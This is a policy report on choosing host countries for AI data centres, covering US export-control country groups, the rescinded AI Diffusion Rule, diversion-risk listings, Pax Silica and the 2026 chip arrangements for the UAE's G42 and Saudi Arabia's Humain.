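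The Amazon data centres struck in the Gulf were cloud sites serving many kinds of customer, so the strikes are imperfect evidence about the risk to AI campuses. An AI campus would probably be a more attractive target, because it puts far more expensive equipment in one place. The strikes are therefore a much stronger argument against putting frontier training in the Gulf than against putting a small inference site there whose work other regions could take over. Training does not need to be near users, and its owner may have no other site large enough to finish the work.

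Sites in the United States and allied countries face threats too. A fire at a French data centre in Strasbourg in 2021 took more than 3.6 million web pages offline. In October 2025, a software defect in northern Virginia set off an AWS outage that lasted about 14 hours, and in November 2026 the company's Tokyo region had problems for almost six hours. American agencies have repeatedly warned that Iranian state hackers, who can attack from beyond missile range, are targeting critical infrastructure.

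But the two AWS outages ended within a day, while the damage in the Gulf has lasted for months. A data centre's risk of physical attack depends more on how far it is from a likely enemy than on whether its host country is an ally. South Korea and Finland are close American allies, but one borders North Korea and the other borders Russia. The continental United States is harder to reach, and an enemy that bombed a data centre there would risk far heavier retaliation than Iran risked by striking one in Bahrain.

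## How governments decide which host countries to trust

A company can measure how far a site is from Iran or Russia. It cannot measure whether the host government will still be on good terms with Washington when the data centre is ten years old. Officials have to guess, and much of the guess concerns host-country alignment: how far a host's interests and conduct fit the policy goals of the government judging it. (The term has nothing to do with aligning AI systems with human values.)

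### What alignment consists of

Alignment has at least six parts, and each matters more for some risks than for others.

| Part | What officials look at | Risk it affects most |
|---|---|---|
| Treaty commitments | Defence pacts, investment treaties, written promises about chips and data | Seizure or pressure by the host |
| Conduct towards China | Chinese investors, suppliers and tenants | Leakage, or a change of sides in a crisis |
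| Export enforcement | Permit laws, customs checks, prosecutions | Diversion of chips |
| Type of government | Elections, independent courts, limits on the security services | Secret access to data and models |
| Stability | The chance of a coup, a revolution or a war | Loss of the whole site |
| Capacity to protect a site | Police, counter-intelligence, air defence | Theft and attack |

A country can do well on one measure of trust and badly on another. Türkiye belongs to NATO, but it had more names than any other country in a batch of 46 additions to the Entity List, the US export blacklist. The reasons for those additions included diverting American goods to Russia, according to Sandler, Travis & Rosenberg's *Export Restrictions Expanded to More Chinese, Russian, Other Entities*. Israel has close ties to Washington and strong air defences, but it went to war with Iran in 2026.

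Some parts of a country's trustworthiness are also much easier to observe than others. Anyone can read a treaty or count prosecutions, but outsiders can only guess whether a country's security service would copy an American AI model, or which side its government would take if the United States and China fought. Official lists of trusted countries tend to rely on the parts that can be observed.

### Country Groups

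American export rules sort countries into lettered groups with numbered subgroups. Countries in A:5 can receive many sensitive goods without individual licences, and those in A:6 can receive fewer. Group B is a long list of countries eligible for some exemptions, and Morgan Lewis' *BIS Adopts 50 Percent Rule* (2025) gives Malaysia and Singapore as examples. Group D covers countries of concern, with D:1 for national security, D:4 for missile technology and D:5 for countries under a US arms embargo, including China. Countries in E:1 and E:2 face the tightest restrictions. A country can belong to several groups at once.

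The United States drew up these groups long before AI data centres became a concern. In October 2023 BIS used them to extend its chip controls, requiring licences for 43 countries in D:1, D:4 and D:5. Mondaq's *Higher Fences And An Increasingly Bigger Yard* (2023) describes this as a response to China's use of other countries to get around the rules. But one of the subgroups is based on missile concerns, which makes it a poor guide to chip smuggling. It included the Gulf states, while Malaysia and Singapore, the source of most later evidence of diversion, stayed outside the licence requirement for another three years.

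The country groups apply to companies as well as territory. BIS's *Guidance Regarding Enforcement of License Requirements for Advanced Computing Items* (2026) confirms that a company with its headquarters or ultimate parent in a D:5 country needs a licence for advanced chips wherever it operates. A Chinese company's subsidiary in Johor, Malaysia, therefore needs a licence regardless of how much BIS trusts Malaysia.

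A&O Shearman's *BIS Interim Final Rule* (2026) explains that the US Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) now presumes it will deny licences to export most advanced chips to countries in group D:5, and approve them for countries in D:1 or D:4. Countries in D:1 or D:4 that also belong to A:5 or A:6 are exempt from this licence requirement. The United Arab Emirates moved from D:4 to A:5 in July 2026, although special rules still apply to its chip imports.

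### The AI Diffusion Rule

In January 2025, a week before leaving office, the Biden administration published a far more ambitious scheme called the Framework for Artificial Intelligence Diffusion. It required a licence for advanced AI chips almost everywhere, then exempted countries and companies according to how far Washington trusted them. Jimmy Goodrich, a consultant to the research organisation RAND, told ChinaTalk that part of the reasoning was that BIS had too few people to find diverted chips by checking data centres one by one, and did not know where all the chips were.

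The rule divided the world into three tiers:

| Tier | Members | Access to advanced AI chips |
|---|---|---|
| Top | The United States and 18 allies | Unlimited, except for companies with parents in the bottom tier |
| Middle | About 120 countries | Limited by national caps, with exceptions |
| Bottom | 23 countries under US arms embargoes, including China and Russia, plus Macau | Presumption of denial |

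BIS set the caps in total processing performance (TPP), its measure of computing power. A chip's TPP is the number of operations it performs per second, in trillions, multiplied by the bit length of each operation. An Nvidia H100 performs about 989 trillion 16-bit operations a second, so its TPP is roughly 15,800. Each middle-tier country had a default cap of 790 million TPP, equal to about 50,000 H100s. That is 0.3% of the world capacity in Stanford's 2026 count, far below the share at which a host might gain leverage.

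There were several ways around the cap. According to Mondaq's *US Department Of Commerce Issues Interim Final Rule* (2025), a government could raise its country's allocation by up to 100% by making security commitments that satisfied Washington. Small buyers could import up to 26.9 million TPP a year, about 1,700 H100s, without a licence.

The largest exception, for validated data centre operators, had two versions. Under the first, a company from the United States or one of the 18 allies could apply for universal status. This single approval would let it build anywhere outside the bottom tier, as long as it kept most of its computing power in top-tier countries. Lennart Heim told ChinaTalk that this could make things easier for American cloud companies.

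A company from the middle tier could apply only for national status, and needed a separate approval for each country where it wanted to build. Hughes Hubbard & Reed's *Navigating New US AI Controls* (2025) puts the limit for one approved company in a country at 633 million TPP in early 2025, rising to just over 5 billion, or about 320,000 H100s, by 2027. These chips did not count against the national cap. A host with three approved companies could have had almost a million H100s by 2027, so the cap mainly restrained companies that the US government had not vetted.

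In return, an approved company had to show that it had no ties to military or military intelligence users, including those of countries not under embargo. It also had to obey American limits on investing in China as if it were an American company. Hughes Hubbard & Reed concluded that the rule would make such companies choose between the United States and China as a supplier.

Many middle-tier countries found their classification insulting as well as economically harmful. India, Israel, Poland and the Emirates were all in the same tier, though their relations with Washington differed widely. Only ten of the EU's 27 members were among the 18 allies, so France could import as many chips as it liked while Poland, also a member of the EU and NATO, could not. The European Commission objected on the day of the announcement, saying the United States should see the EU as an economic opportunity, not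 a security risk.

Companies in these countries complained that the rule put them at a disadvantage to American competitors. A Polish cloud company without national status would have had to compete with other importers for a share of Poland's quota, while an American rival with universal status could build data centres in Poland under a separate allowance. Many American companies also opposed the rule, because it limited their sales.

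In May 2025, days before most companies had to comply, the Trump administration announced that it would not enforce the AI Diffusion Rule. BIS said the rule's country tiers would have damaged relations with dozens of countries. It kept the older controls, so exports to most of the Middle East still needed licences, according to Mondaq's *BIS Rescinds Its AI Diffusion Rule And Issues Compliance Guidance*. BIS did not formally repeal the rule until November 2026.

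Because nobody enforced the caps, there is no evidence of whether they would have reduced smuggling or pushed buyers towards Huawei. The tiers were crude, but each government could tell from them how many chips to expect and how to get more. Under the case-by-case deals that followed, some countries got far more chips than the default cap allowed, while others could not know in advance what Washington would ask of them.

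### Five countries named for diversion risk

On 16 November 2026 the US Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) announced that exports of advanced AI chips to Brazil, Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore and Thailand would need licences. BIS's *Addressing Remote Access to Advanced Semiconductors* (2026) gives the reason as a "higher-than-normal risk of diversion". The Secretary of Commerce can add other countries after consulting the Secretary of State or the president's national security adviser.

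BIS judges each licence application on its merits. The National Law Review (2026) lists three considerations: the effect on American national security and foreign policy, how well the host country's export controls work, and how far its government coordinates enforcement with BIS. The last two concern the host country more than the applicant, so BIS could refuse a licence to a Malaysian company with perfect records if Malaysian customs officers were careless.

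Judging a company by its host country's export enforcement makes sense if the main fear is that somebody will resell the chips, since border checks then matter more than the company's promises. This is harsh on a company that never lets its chips leave the building, but it gives local companies a reason to press their governments for better enforcement.

Malaysia shows how hard it is to judge export controls. Its July 2025 permit law requires exporters of advanced American chips to give 30 days' notice and report any reasonable suspicion of misuse, according to The Japan Times' *Malaysia controls AI chip exports as U.S. targets China smuggling* (2025). These rules are serious on paper, but smugglers do not give notice, and Malaysia's trade minister doubted he had legal grounds to investigate Speedmatrix. BIS put Singapore on the list even though it has prosecuted suspected smugglers and joined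 the American inspection of Megaspeed.

One possible explanation is that Singapore's enforcement is good by international standards but still too weak for the enormous number of chips its companies buy. Another is that BIS judges countries by the cases that have come to light, which makes a government that investigates smuggling look worse than one that ignores it. If BIS does not give credit for investigations, other governments will have less reason to start them.

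Brazil is harder to explain, since the best-known diversion cases come from Southeast Asia. On ChinaTalk in January 2025, Dylan Patel of SemiAnalysis named Brazil and Malaysia as places where Chinese companies could use data centres beyond American control. Yet in July 2025 CNAS recommended Brazil as one of six priority partners for the United States. The two judgements are compatible because CNAS wanted to court countries that had not chosen a side, and Chinese companies are likely to be customers in those countries too.

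The new list does not match the old groups well. A company in a D:4 country has a presumption of approval, while a company in Singapore has none. Subsidiaries of American companies need no licence in the five countries, provided the exporter sends monthly reports. BIS is therefore willing to trust American companies in countries where it does not trust local companies.

Under the rule, the United States may also penalise governments that tolerate evasion. It may restrict imports from their countries, require more licences or lower their status in the export control system. The last two penalties concern chips and technology, but import restrictions could hurt farmers and factories that have nothing to do with AI.

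### Pax Silica

One day before BIS named Singapore as a diversion risk, Singapore signed a pledge with the United States to protect the same technology. The pledge was part of Pax Silica, a group that the US State Department started in December 2025 to secure AI supply chains. Singapore was one of seven countries to sign the group's founding declaration, which AsiaOne's *Singapore joins US-led multilateral 'Pax Silica' partnership on artificial intelligence* describes as non-binding. The United Arab Emirates joined in January 2026 and India in February.

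Bean's *The Purpose and Promise of Pax Silica* reports that by summer Pax Silica included 24 countries, the EU and Taiwan. Bean also reports criticism that the group is unfocused, centred on the United States and missing important countries such as Canada. Canada had been one of the 18 top-tier allies in the AI Diffusion Rule. The members named in The National's *US expands Pax Silica consortium's AI footprint* (2026) include none of the other four countries on the diversion list.

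The November pledge, called the San Francisco Declaration, has nine signatories besides the United States: Australia, India, Israel, Japan, Qatar, Singapore, South Korea, the United Arab Emirates and the United Kingdom. They agree that sensitive technology and critical infrastructure need protection from theft, smuggling and hostile control. The text, which Tulsa Today's *Secure Foundations* (2026) reprints, reaffirms cooperation on enforcing each country's own policies. The State Department proposed five working groups, including one on security and resilience. (Official American texts now say "super intelligence" instead of "artificial intelligence", because of an executive order.)

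Anews' *US, 9 partners sign agreement to secure AI supply chains* (2026) reported that Germany, Sweden, the Netherlands and the European Commission were expected to join the agreement. China's foreign ministry objected to closed groups and to dividing countries by ideology, according to VOA's *US, nine partners sign SI supply chain accord ahead of Trump-Xi meeting* (2026).

A signature is weak evidence of alignment because it is easy for a government to give. Hindustan Times' *San Francisco Declaration* suggests that the real test is whether partners' access to chips, minerals and energy infrastructure changes. Singapore's access worsened within days.

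This may be partly because different parts of the American government judge different things. The State Department runs Pax Silica and wants partners that can contribute minerals, factories, ports or money. The Treasury and the National Security Council wrote the November export rule, according to BIS's announcement. WilmerHale's *US Government Restricts Remote Access To Advanced AI Chips* (2026) takes this unusual attribution as a sign that agencies disagreed about whether to issue the rule. Singapore can be both a valuable supply-chain partner and a place where smugglers buy chips.

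Israel signed the pledge, but companies based there cannot qualify as "authorised" chip designers under the new rule because the country is outside groups A:1 and A:5. The rule restricts certain advanced chips unless BIS has approved or authorised their designer. Holland & Knight's *Controls In The Cloud* (2026) predicts immediate disruption for Israeli designers without individual approval.

### Three yardsticks and four countries

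Think tanks have proposed other ways to choose hosts. Brookings would consider the kind of work done at a site, who owns and operates it, the host's laws and security capabilities, and the host's strategic alignment with the United States, but its scoping paper does not rank countries. CNAS picks the Emirates, Saudi Arabia, Brazil, India, Australia and the United Kingdom for their strategic importance, need for computing power and potential for closer alignment. In the Carnegie study, Phillips-Robins and colleagues put democracies first, arguing that they have "a narrow window to pull ahead" in AI infrastructure.

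The table applies these criteria to four countries. Only CNAS's choice of Britain and India is a direct recommendation; the rest is inference.

| Country | Brookings | CNAS | Phillips-Robins and colleagues |
|---|---|---|---|
| United Kingdom | Suitable for most work, after checking British powers to demand data | A trusted partner for frontier AI | A natural choice |
| India | Depends on the operator and the work | A partner to draw closer, with less powerful clusters | Favoured as a large democracy |
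| Malaysia | Customer services under an American operator are easiest to defend | Not a priority partner | Depends on how democratic it has to be |
| Israel | Strong security services, but too exposed to missiles for training that cannot move | Not a priority partner | Favoured politically, though war raises costs |

All three would accept Britain, as did the AI Diffusion Rule, but they differ more on India. CNAS would keep frontier training in the United States and its closest allies, and treats India as a country still to be won over. There is less reason to restrict India under a policy that puts democracies first. Official lists also differ. The United States moved India into the favoured A:5 group in 2018, but the Biden administration put it in the middle tier in 2025.

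Malaysia is hard to judge by its type of government. It holds competitive elections, and in 2018 voters removed a coalition that had governed since independence. Freedom House, an American organisation that rates political rights and civil liberties, lowered India from "free" to "partly free" in 2021, which put it in the same category as Malaysia. A test of democracy might exclude both countries or admit both, depending on how strict it was. Yet American officials treat them very differently, mainly because of Malaysia's Chinese customers and the smuggling allegations.

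CNAS's criteria might well support a partnership with Israel, which is strategically important and closely tied to Washington, but CNAS chose other countries. Brookings treats physical vulnerability as a separate risk that no agreement with the host can remove. On that view, Israel could be an excellent place for research but, because of its location, a bad one for a data-centre campus that would take years to replace.

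These disagreements arise partly because the assessments measure different things. CNAS looks mainly at where the United States can gain influence, so it includes countries whose loyalty is uncertain. Brookings focuses more on what could go wrong at a particular site. The Carnegie study is also about who should hold power in a world shaped by AI, and on that criterion even a well-behaved autocracy would rank below a democracy. Its own financial model ranks the Emirates first for returns, so preferring democracies might mean accepting lower returns.

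Brookings' approach is the most useful for deciding about a single building, because it considers the work done there as well as the country. But it doesn't specify how much risk is too much, so two officials could answer all its questions the same way and still disagree about whether to approve the site.

### Alignment can change before the chips wear out

Even a stable democracy can change its policy towards China within months, whereas the Carnegie model assumes that a data centre operates for twelve years. In January 2020 Britain allowed Huawei a limited role in its 5G networks. In July it ordered operators to remove all the company's 5G equipment by the end of 2027, a reversal that suited Washington.

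Iran went from being a US ally to an adversary. The United States delivered 79 F-14 fighters to the Shah's government in the 1970s. After the 1979 revolution, the United States cut off spare parts, but Iran kept some of the aircraft flying for decades. If a country hosting an AI data centre turned hostile, the chips would lose their value much faster than the fighters did, but the site's power connection would not.

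The government assessing a host country can also change its own policy. Suppose a Malaysian company had approved a data centre in January 2025 and needed 22 months to open it, the time Phillips-Robins and colleagues estimate for the Emirates. Washington had just announced a national cap on chips. By May it had effectively abandoned the cap, and by the opening in November 2026 the company needed a licence for any further chips. Malaysia's relations with China had changed much less in that time than American policy had. If the site then ran for twelve years, it would operate through three American presidential elections.

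Officials can judge a country more reliably for a shipment of chips than for the building that will hold them, because the building will be in use for longer. They can reconsider each time the owner replaces its chips, but they cannot move the building or its substation. For the longer commitment, independent courts and treaties with long notice periods are better evidence than a friendly president or prime minister, because a new leader cannot change them quickly.

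### Aligned in one field, hedging in another

Few hosts side with Washington on everything. India joined Pax Silica and has its own reasons to distrust China, including a deadly border clash in 2020. But it signed a contract for Russian S-400 air defence missiles in October 2018, two months after the United States moved India into A:5. The United States also added five Indian companies to the Entity List in the same batch as the 14 Turkish ones.

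Israel is one of America's closest military partners, but in 2021 a port run by a Chinese state-owned company opened in Haifa despite American objections. Ports are among the infrastructure that the San Francisco Declaration is meant to protect. Malaysia has told data centre operators to obey American rules, but it has also considered using Huawei chips for a national project.

How much a host country's ties to a rival matter depends on the risk. India's purchase of Russian missiles is weak evidence about whether it would let Chinese companies rent American chips, but it matters more if the concern is that chips will reach Russia. A Chinese-run port in Haifa might help China watch ships, but it would not give anyone access to a server room in Tel Aviv.

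A single score for each country would hide such differences. Suppose officials scored each of the six parts of alignment out of ten. A country that scored two for export enforcement and nine for everything else would average 7.8, and would look safer than a country that scored seven for everything. The first country might be a better place for an American company to run its own sealed machines, but it would be a worse place to sell thousands of loose chips to local dealers.

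Host countries have sound reasons to hedge between the United States and China. A government that gave up all its Chinese customers and suppliers would depend on American licences, and the rules for these have changed repeatedly since 2023. Each time the United States changes its list of trusted countries, those on the list have another reason to keep a second supplier. David Bach, president of the Swiss business school IMD, told The National that unpredictable American policy was a risk for the Gulf but also a "tremendous opportunity", because companies were looking for more stable places to put their data (*Trump's threat on AI data centres could be an opportunity*).

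## The United Arab Emirates and Saudi Arabia: how two hosts were judged

In November 2025 the United States let one company in the United Arab Emirates and one in Saudi Arabia buy the same number of advanced AI chips. Eight months later it moved the Emirates, but not Saudi Arabia, into the export category for its closest partners. Both are Gulf monarchies with oil money, cheap energy and strong trade ties to China, so comparing them is one of the few ways to find out which aspects of alignment Washington rewards.

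### G42's break with Huawei

G42, the Emirates' leading AI company, would run much of the country's American hardware. Sheikh Tahnoon bin Zayed Al Nahyan, the country's national security adviser and the president's brother, controls the company, which makes it hard to treat G42 as an ordinary commercial buyer.

G42 used to work with Huawei. That became a liability in October 2023, when BIS began requiring licences for advanced chips sent to the Gulf. In 2024 Microsoft agreed to invest $1.5 billion in G42, which promised to use American technology instead of Chinese. Tarun Chhabra, a technology adviser in the Biden White House, called the switch "generally a positive development", according to Silicon's *US Moves To Facilitate AI Chip Shipments To Middle East*. CoinGape's *UAE's Top AI Firm G42 Considers Selling Majority Stake to US Companies* reports that G42 also gave up its Huawei equipment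 and its stake in ByteDance in 2024, and that Microsoft has a seat on G42's board.

G42's change of suppliers looks like a success for American chip controls, since it came only after the company needed American permission to buy the best chips. But American suspicion continued after G42 got rid of the equipment. Just Security reports that in 2025 the State Department was still hinting at concern about sending sensitive technology to the Emirates, and members of Congress repeated intelligence agencies' warnings about the country's wider relationship with China.

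Also in 2024, the Commerce Department began offering data centres in the region a general approval, so that they would not need a licence for every shipment of chips. To qualify, a data centre had to disclose its current and potential customers, report to Washington and let American officials inspect the site. The department would limit the quantity of chips, and might ask the host government for assurances. Holland & Knight note that the department's Bureau of Industry and Security abolished the programme in November 2026, but its terms are a useful standard for judging what G42 has received since.

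### A five-gigawatt plan and a first batch of chips

In May 2025 the American and Emirati governments agreed on a framework for technology cooperation. It included the 5-gigawatt campus planned for Abu Dhabi, according to Morgan Lewis' *BIS Upgrades UAE Export Control Status* (2026). G42 is building the campus's first gigawatt, called Stargate UAE, with OpenAI, Oracle, Nvidia, Cisco and the Japanese investor SoftBank. In November 2025 Microsoft announced a separate $15.2 billion plan for the Emirates, according to The National's *Abu Dhabi's MGX emerges as major winner in Anthropic IPO* (2026).

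Few chips followed at first, because exports to the Gulf still needed licences. In November 2025, the Commerce Department let G42 buy up to 35,000 of Nvidia's Blackwell chips. It gave the same permission to Humain, an AI company owned by Saudi Arabia's sovereign wealth fund.

Just Security estimates that this is enough chips for a 100-megawatt data centre in each country. At that rate, the first gigawatt of Stargate UAE would need about 350,000 chips and the whole campus 1.75 million, so G42's licence covered about 2% of the chips planned for the campus. G42 had wanted 100,000 chips a year. Humain had talked of 600,000 over three years and got permission for less than 6% of that.

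The Commerce Department attached security and reporting requirements to the sales. It reportedly approved the sales to the Emirates only after pressing the country to carry out its investment pledges. Deliveries were slow. Saudi Arabia's Humain received at least some Blackwell chips in December 2025, while by July 2026 only a "first batch" of unstated size had reached the Emirati company G42. The Emirates had been promised far more chips than Saudi Arabia, but until that summer they had no obvious lead in chips delivered.

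### What the July 2026 rule changed

On 10 July 2026, BIS issued a new rule for the Emirates, which appears in the Federal Register as *Enhanced Favorable Treatment for the United Arab Emirates*. The rule removes the country from Country Groups D:3 and D:4, which concern chemical and biological weapons and missile technology, and adds it to A:5, whose members normally receive AI chips without a licence. However, BIS still requires a licence for these chips to go to the Emirates unless the recipient and every end user are on a list of approved entities.

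| Recipient in the Emirates | Advanced AI chips | Exemption for other sensitive goods | End date |
|---|---|---|---|
| Government agencies, including the armed forces | No licence | Yes | None |
| G42 and Core42 | No licence | No | 6 April 2027 |
| Amazon, Apple, Google, Meta, Microsoft, OpenAI, Oracle, xAI and their subsidiaries | No licence | Yes | None |
| MGX | Licence needed, but BIS intends to review applications favourably | No | Not applicable |
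| Other companies, including other state-owned ones | Licence needed | No, unless BIS approves them | Not applicable |

The exemption in the third column, called Strategic Trade Authorization, covers some military goods, satellites and equipment for industries such as oil and nuclear power. American companies can use it to import thermal cameras and other security equipment for their data centres. G42 and Core42 get the chips but not this wider exemption.

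Few companies, even American ones, are on the list. Anthropic is not, although MGX is one of its largest institutional investors. Companies must apply to BIS to join, and the Secretary of Commerce has 30 days to decide after consulting the Secretary of State and the president's national security adviser.

BIS expects the rule to save exporters only about 50 licence applications a year, but a single application could cover tens of thousands of chips and take months. An American company with a half-finished building in Abu Dhabi may benefit far more from the time saved than from the reduced paperwork.

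The rule does not limit the number of chips, whereas the 2025 deal reportedly allowed 500,000 a year. Under the licence system, Washington could have blocked any shipment. Its main leverage over G42 is now the rule's expiry in April 2027. G42 could in theory buy as many chips as possible before then, but it would need finished buildings and power to use them.

The Emirates were never in D:5, the arms-embargo group, contrary to some accounts of the change. A Wall Street Journal article, which Hindustan Times published as *U.A.E. Rewarded With Coveted AI Chips for Supporting U.S. War in Iran*, says that the Emirates had been in a group with China and Yemen. That is true of the missile group, which also includes Israel.

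The approval covers only deliveries to addresses in the Emirates, so it would not let G42 send chips to a new site in Malaysia. An unlisted Emirati cloud company still needs a licence, and G42 would need one to transfer its chips to such a company. Morgan Lewis writes that the rule "does not generally ease exports" of advanced chips to the Emirates, which is closer to the text than other accounts that suggest all limits on chips have ended. Just Security, for example, writes that companies such as G42 can now buy millions of chips and build huge data centres "at home and abroad".

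### Whether G42 has to become American

BIS writes in its explanation of the rule that G42 and Core42 will have to apply to keep their approval if they fail to "become U.S. companies" by 6 April 2027, but it does not define that phrase. The binding part of the rule does not mention this condition and ends the approval on that date unless BIS gives notice otherwise. Even if G42 had American owners, it would therefore be wise to get BIS's decision in writing.

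The condition has puzzled export lawyers, according to EnterpriseAM's *Will G42 become a US company?* (2026). Becoming American could mean registering G42 in a US state, selling a majority stake to American investors, or putting its most sensitive business under a separate American board. If G42 registered in Delaware but Sheikh Tahnoon kept control, the Emirati state would have as much influence over the server rooms as before. A majority sale could put an American company in charge of the passwords and the customer list, although Abu Dhabi would still control the land and the electricity.

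Emirati officials have indicated that G42 plans to have mostly American owners, the Journal reported in July. Bloomberg reported in September that G42 had held exploratory talks about selling a majority stake. The company told EnterpriseAM only that it already had substantial American ties and would comply with all requirements. June Park, a political economist at Singapore Management University's Centre for Digital Law, expects Abu Dhabi to try to keep the approval without restructuring the company, according to EnterpriseAM's *A chip deadline and a war* (2026).

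The Emirates have a commercial reason to hesitate. G42 sells "sovereign AI" to governments and important industries in the Middle East and Africa, promising that they can use its data centres while keeping legal and political control of their data. If G42 became an American company, it would have to obey American warrants for data wherever it was stored. Andrew Leber, a political scientist at Tulane University, told EnterpriseAM that this would "fatally compromise" the product. A customer in Kenya or Egypt that chose G42 to avoid American law would have little reason to keep using it.

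EnterpriseAM offers three explanations for the condition. Washington may want a way out if it learns that technology is reaching China. It may want something to trade in wider economic talks. Or it may want a stake in G42, like the one the Trump administration has taken in the chip maker Intel. If the concern is China, a majority sale could help by giving an American owner the power to refuse Chinese customers. If Washington mainly wants something to trade, it would do better to leave the terms vague and renew the approval for short periods.

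Abu Dhabi can resist American pressure. Microsoft and the American investment firm Silver Lake own shares in G42 and would lose money if G42's chip supply stopped. American AI companies also need Emirati money. In 2026 MGX co-led a $30 billion funding round for Anthropic and a $122 billion round for OpenAI, and took part in a $20 billion round for xAI. By the end of Anthropic's first day of trading in November, MGX had an unrealised gain of roughly $20 billion on its stake, a spokesperson told The National. A quarrel with Abu Dhabi could therefore deprive American AI companies of a major source of capital, although MGX's shareholdings give it no control over American policy.

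### Washington's reasons for the upgrade

BIS gives four main reasons for the July rule. The United States designated the Emirates a Major Defense Partner in September 2024, a status that only India had at the time. The Emirates then "played a key role" in the American war against Iran. They are also a large trading partner and investor. Finally, BIS says the Emirates have a sound export control system, and that BIS keeps an export control officer there to work with local authorities.

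The war seems to have mattered most. Emirati officials first lobbied against it, but took an aggressive position after Iran attacked their country. According to the Journal, the Emirates carried out dozens of airstrikes on Iran, intercepted hundreds of missiles and helped keep oil moving through the Strait of Hormuz. An American official told the paper this had shown the White House that the country was a reliable ally.

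Emirati officials had been asking for better access to chips since the last two years of the Biden administration, and they used the war to renew the request. After the fighting started, they went directly to the White House and cited India as a precedent. India became a Major Defense Partner in 2016 and joined the US export-control group A:5 in 2018. The Emirates went from the first status to the second in 22 months.

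Supporters also see commercial and strategic benefits in the rule. Freifeld's (2026) Reuters report, *US makes it easier to export Nvidia AI chips and military equipment*, points to new revenue for American technology companies and the Emirates' growing role in American strategy towards Iran. Jeffrey Kessler, who runs BIS, told a House committee that the agreement was one of the administration's most significant achievements.

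G42's history is a stronger argument for the rule. The company dropped Huawei as a supplier to work with American ones. If it had then spent years waiting for a fraction of the promised chips, other Gulf companies might have concluded that leaving Chinese suppliers brought little benefit. The Emirates have also tied themselves to the United States in ways that would be expensive to undo. Core42 is expanding a data centre at Lake Mariner, New York, from 18 to 60 megawatts, where American authorities could seize its equipment. MGX plans to invest up to 80% of its portfolio in American projects.

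The argument about export controls is less convincing, at least on the public evidence. BIS describes the Emirates as a regional leader in controlling sensitive trade but gives no figures for inspections, seizures or prosecutions. It also acknowledges that smuggling networks could try to exploit the country's ports and new status. Singapore has prosecuted suspected smugglers, yet BIS still named it as a diversion risk. BIS has not published enough to show that it applied the same standard to both countries.

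### What the critics say Washington gave away

Just Security's main complaint is that the United States received too little in return. It found no new Emirati security commitments and no visible concessions on relations with China or Russia. The promised change in G42's ownership would be a concession if it happened, but Washington could have asked for the sale before giving the company nine months of free access to chips.

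The two governments may have agreed on more than they have published. BIS says they have worked for years on protecting technology, and Morgan Lewis notes that some Emirati companies built compliance systems to satisfy earlier licences. But the July rule does not itself require G42 to disclose its customers or admit American inspectors, both of which the 2024 programme would have required. Any such protection now depends on private agreements, the company's own choices or the threat of losing approval in April.

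Michael Sobolik of the Hudson Institute, a conservative think tank in Washington, told the Journal that the Emirates had been a great partner against Iran, but that this did not show they could keep a data centre secure. Their success in shooting down missiles is some evidence that they can protect a building, but almost none about whether an administrator might copy a customer's model weights, or whether G42 would recognise a Chinese company behind a Singaporean name.

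#### The Emirati stake in World Liberty Financial

The rule also raises a question about the president's finances. Four days before Trump's second inauguration in January 2025, Sheikh Tahnoon and others agreed to pay $500 million for 49% of World Liberty Financial, a cryptocurrency company that the Trump family had recently started. In his financial disclosures for 2025, Trump reported receiving $263 million from the sale, one of his largest sources of income that year.

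The White House denies any conflict of interest. At the House hearing, Sydney Kamlager-Dove, a Democratic member of Congress, said the arrangement "could be an illegal pay-to-play scheme". Kessler replied that he had not discussed chips for the Emirates with Trump family members or World Liberty executives.

Kessler's answer covers his own conversations, but the Emirati officials had taken their case directly to the White House. The broad denial is also hard to accept, because a president who has received $263 million from a deal with a foreign official has a financial reason to stay on good terms with him. That is a conflict of interest even if it affects no decision and nobody did anything illegal.

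The published facts do not show whether the money changed the decision. Tahnoon had already invested when the Commerce Department approved the November 2025 licences, yet G42 got no more chips than Humain and then waited months for most of them. If the stake had bought special treatment, the Emirates should have got ahead of Saudi Arabia sooner. But the investment may have helped Emirati officials get a hearing when the war gave them a better argument. The Biden administration, which had no such tie, had refused them.

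The dispute matters to a company planning a data centre even if the allegation is false. Just Security warns that a later president could regard the upgrade as a personal favour and reverse it. BIS issued the rule without first inviting public comment, which is not required for export control rules, and a later administration could withdraw it just as quickly.

### Whether Chinese companies can rent chips from G42

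Just Security wrote in July that lifting the controls had removed limits on China's remote access to data centres in the Emirates, because Washington had imposed those limits through export licences that no longer applied.

That was largely right at the time. According to WilmerHale, BIS had long advised that renting out computing power was not an export, because the provider sent the customer no chips, software or technology. A licence could prohibit Chinese tenants, but an approved company no longer needed one.

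Yet BIS left one set of controls in place. Under the July rule, approval "does not overcome" the licence requirements in part 744 of the export regulations, which depend on who uses an item and for what. BIS said in November that one of these requirements already covered any data centre where a Chinese company used more than half of the computing power. It would not have covered a Chinese tenant using a smaller share. BIS also told companies that had broken the requirement to report themselves.

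The November 2026 rule on remote access closes most of that gap. It requires data centres to get a licence before supplying more than the equivalent of about 760 H100s of computing power to companies with headquarters or a parent in China or another D:5 country. BIS put this requirement in part 744, as section 744.24, and wrote that it applies to data centres "wherever located". Since the July approval does not override part 744, G42 and Core42 should need a licence to rent more than that amount to a Chinese company.

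Lawyers' accounts support this reading. Holland & Knight describe an exception for approved entities in the Emirates, but it belongs to the separate requirement for shipping chips to the country. WilmerHale find no exception in the data centre rule for sites that American companies run, so it also binds Microsoft and OpenAI in Abu Dhabi. The rule's main exception is for systems that only recommend products or content, such as those of online shops. National Law Review's *BIS Targets Remote Access to Advanced Computing* (2026) notes that the rule can also apply to chips that are already installed if their owner starts renting them to a Chinese company.

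So the criticism was fair from 10 July to 19 November, but is now mostly out of date as a statement of law. WilmerHale question, though, whether Congress has given BIS the power to regulate renting at all. If a court decided it had not, the July rule would again leave approved Emirati companies with few limits on their Chinese tenants.

The complaint about lost oversight is harder to answer. A ban on renting to Chinese companies works only if somebody notices violations. Under a licence, BIS could demand regular reports as a condition of sale. For approved companies, it has to rely more on suppliers' checks, its officer in the country and the companies' fear of losing approval. Just Security adds that the American government now has less legal authority to protect model weights in the Emirates. The November rule does not address this, because a ban on renting chips does not stop a spy from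 stealing a model.

### Saudi Arabia's licences

Saudi Arabia can still get advanced American chips. Humain has Blackwell chips, and some Saudi government services were reportedly using them by July. In August, systems with AMD's MI355X chips began serving Humain's customers in Saudi Arabia and abroad, according to TradeArabia's *AMD, Cisco and HUMAIN expand Saudi AI infrastructure* (2026). BIS also presumes that it will approve licences for Saudi Arabia, because it is a D:4 country. The practical difference is that Humain, and any American company building in the kingdom, must still apply, wait and accept conditions.

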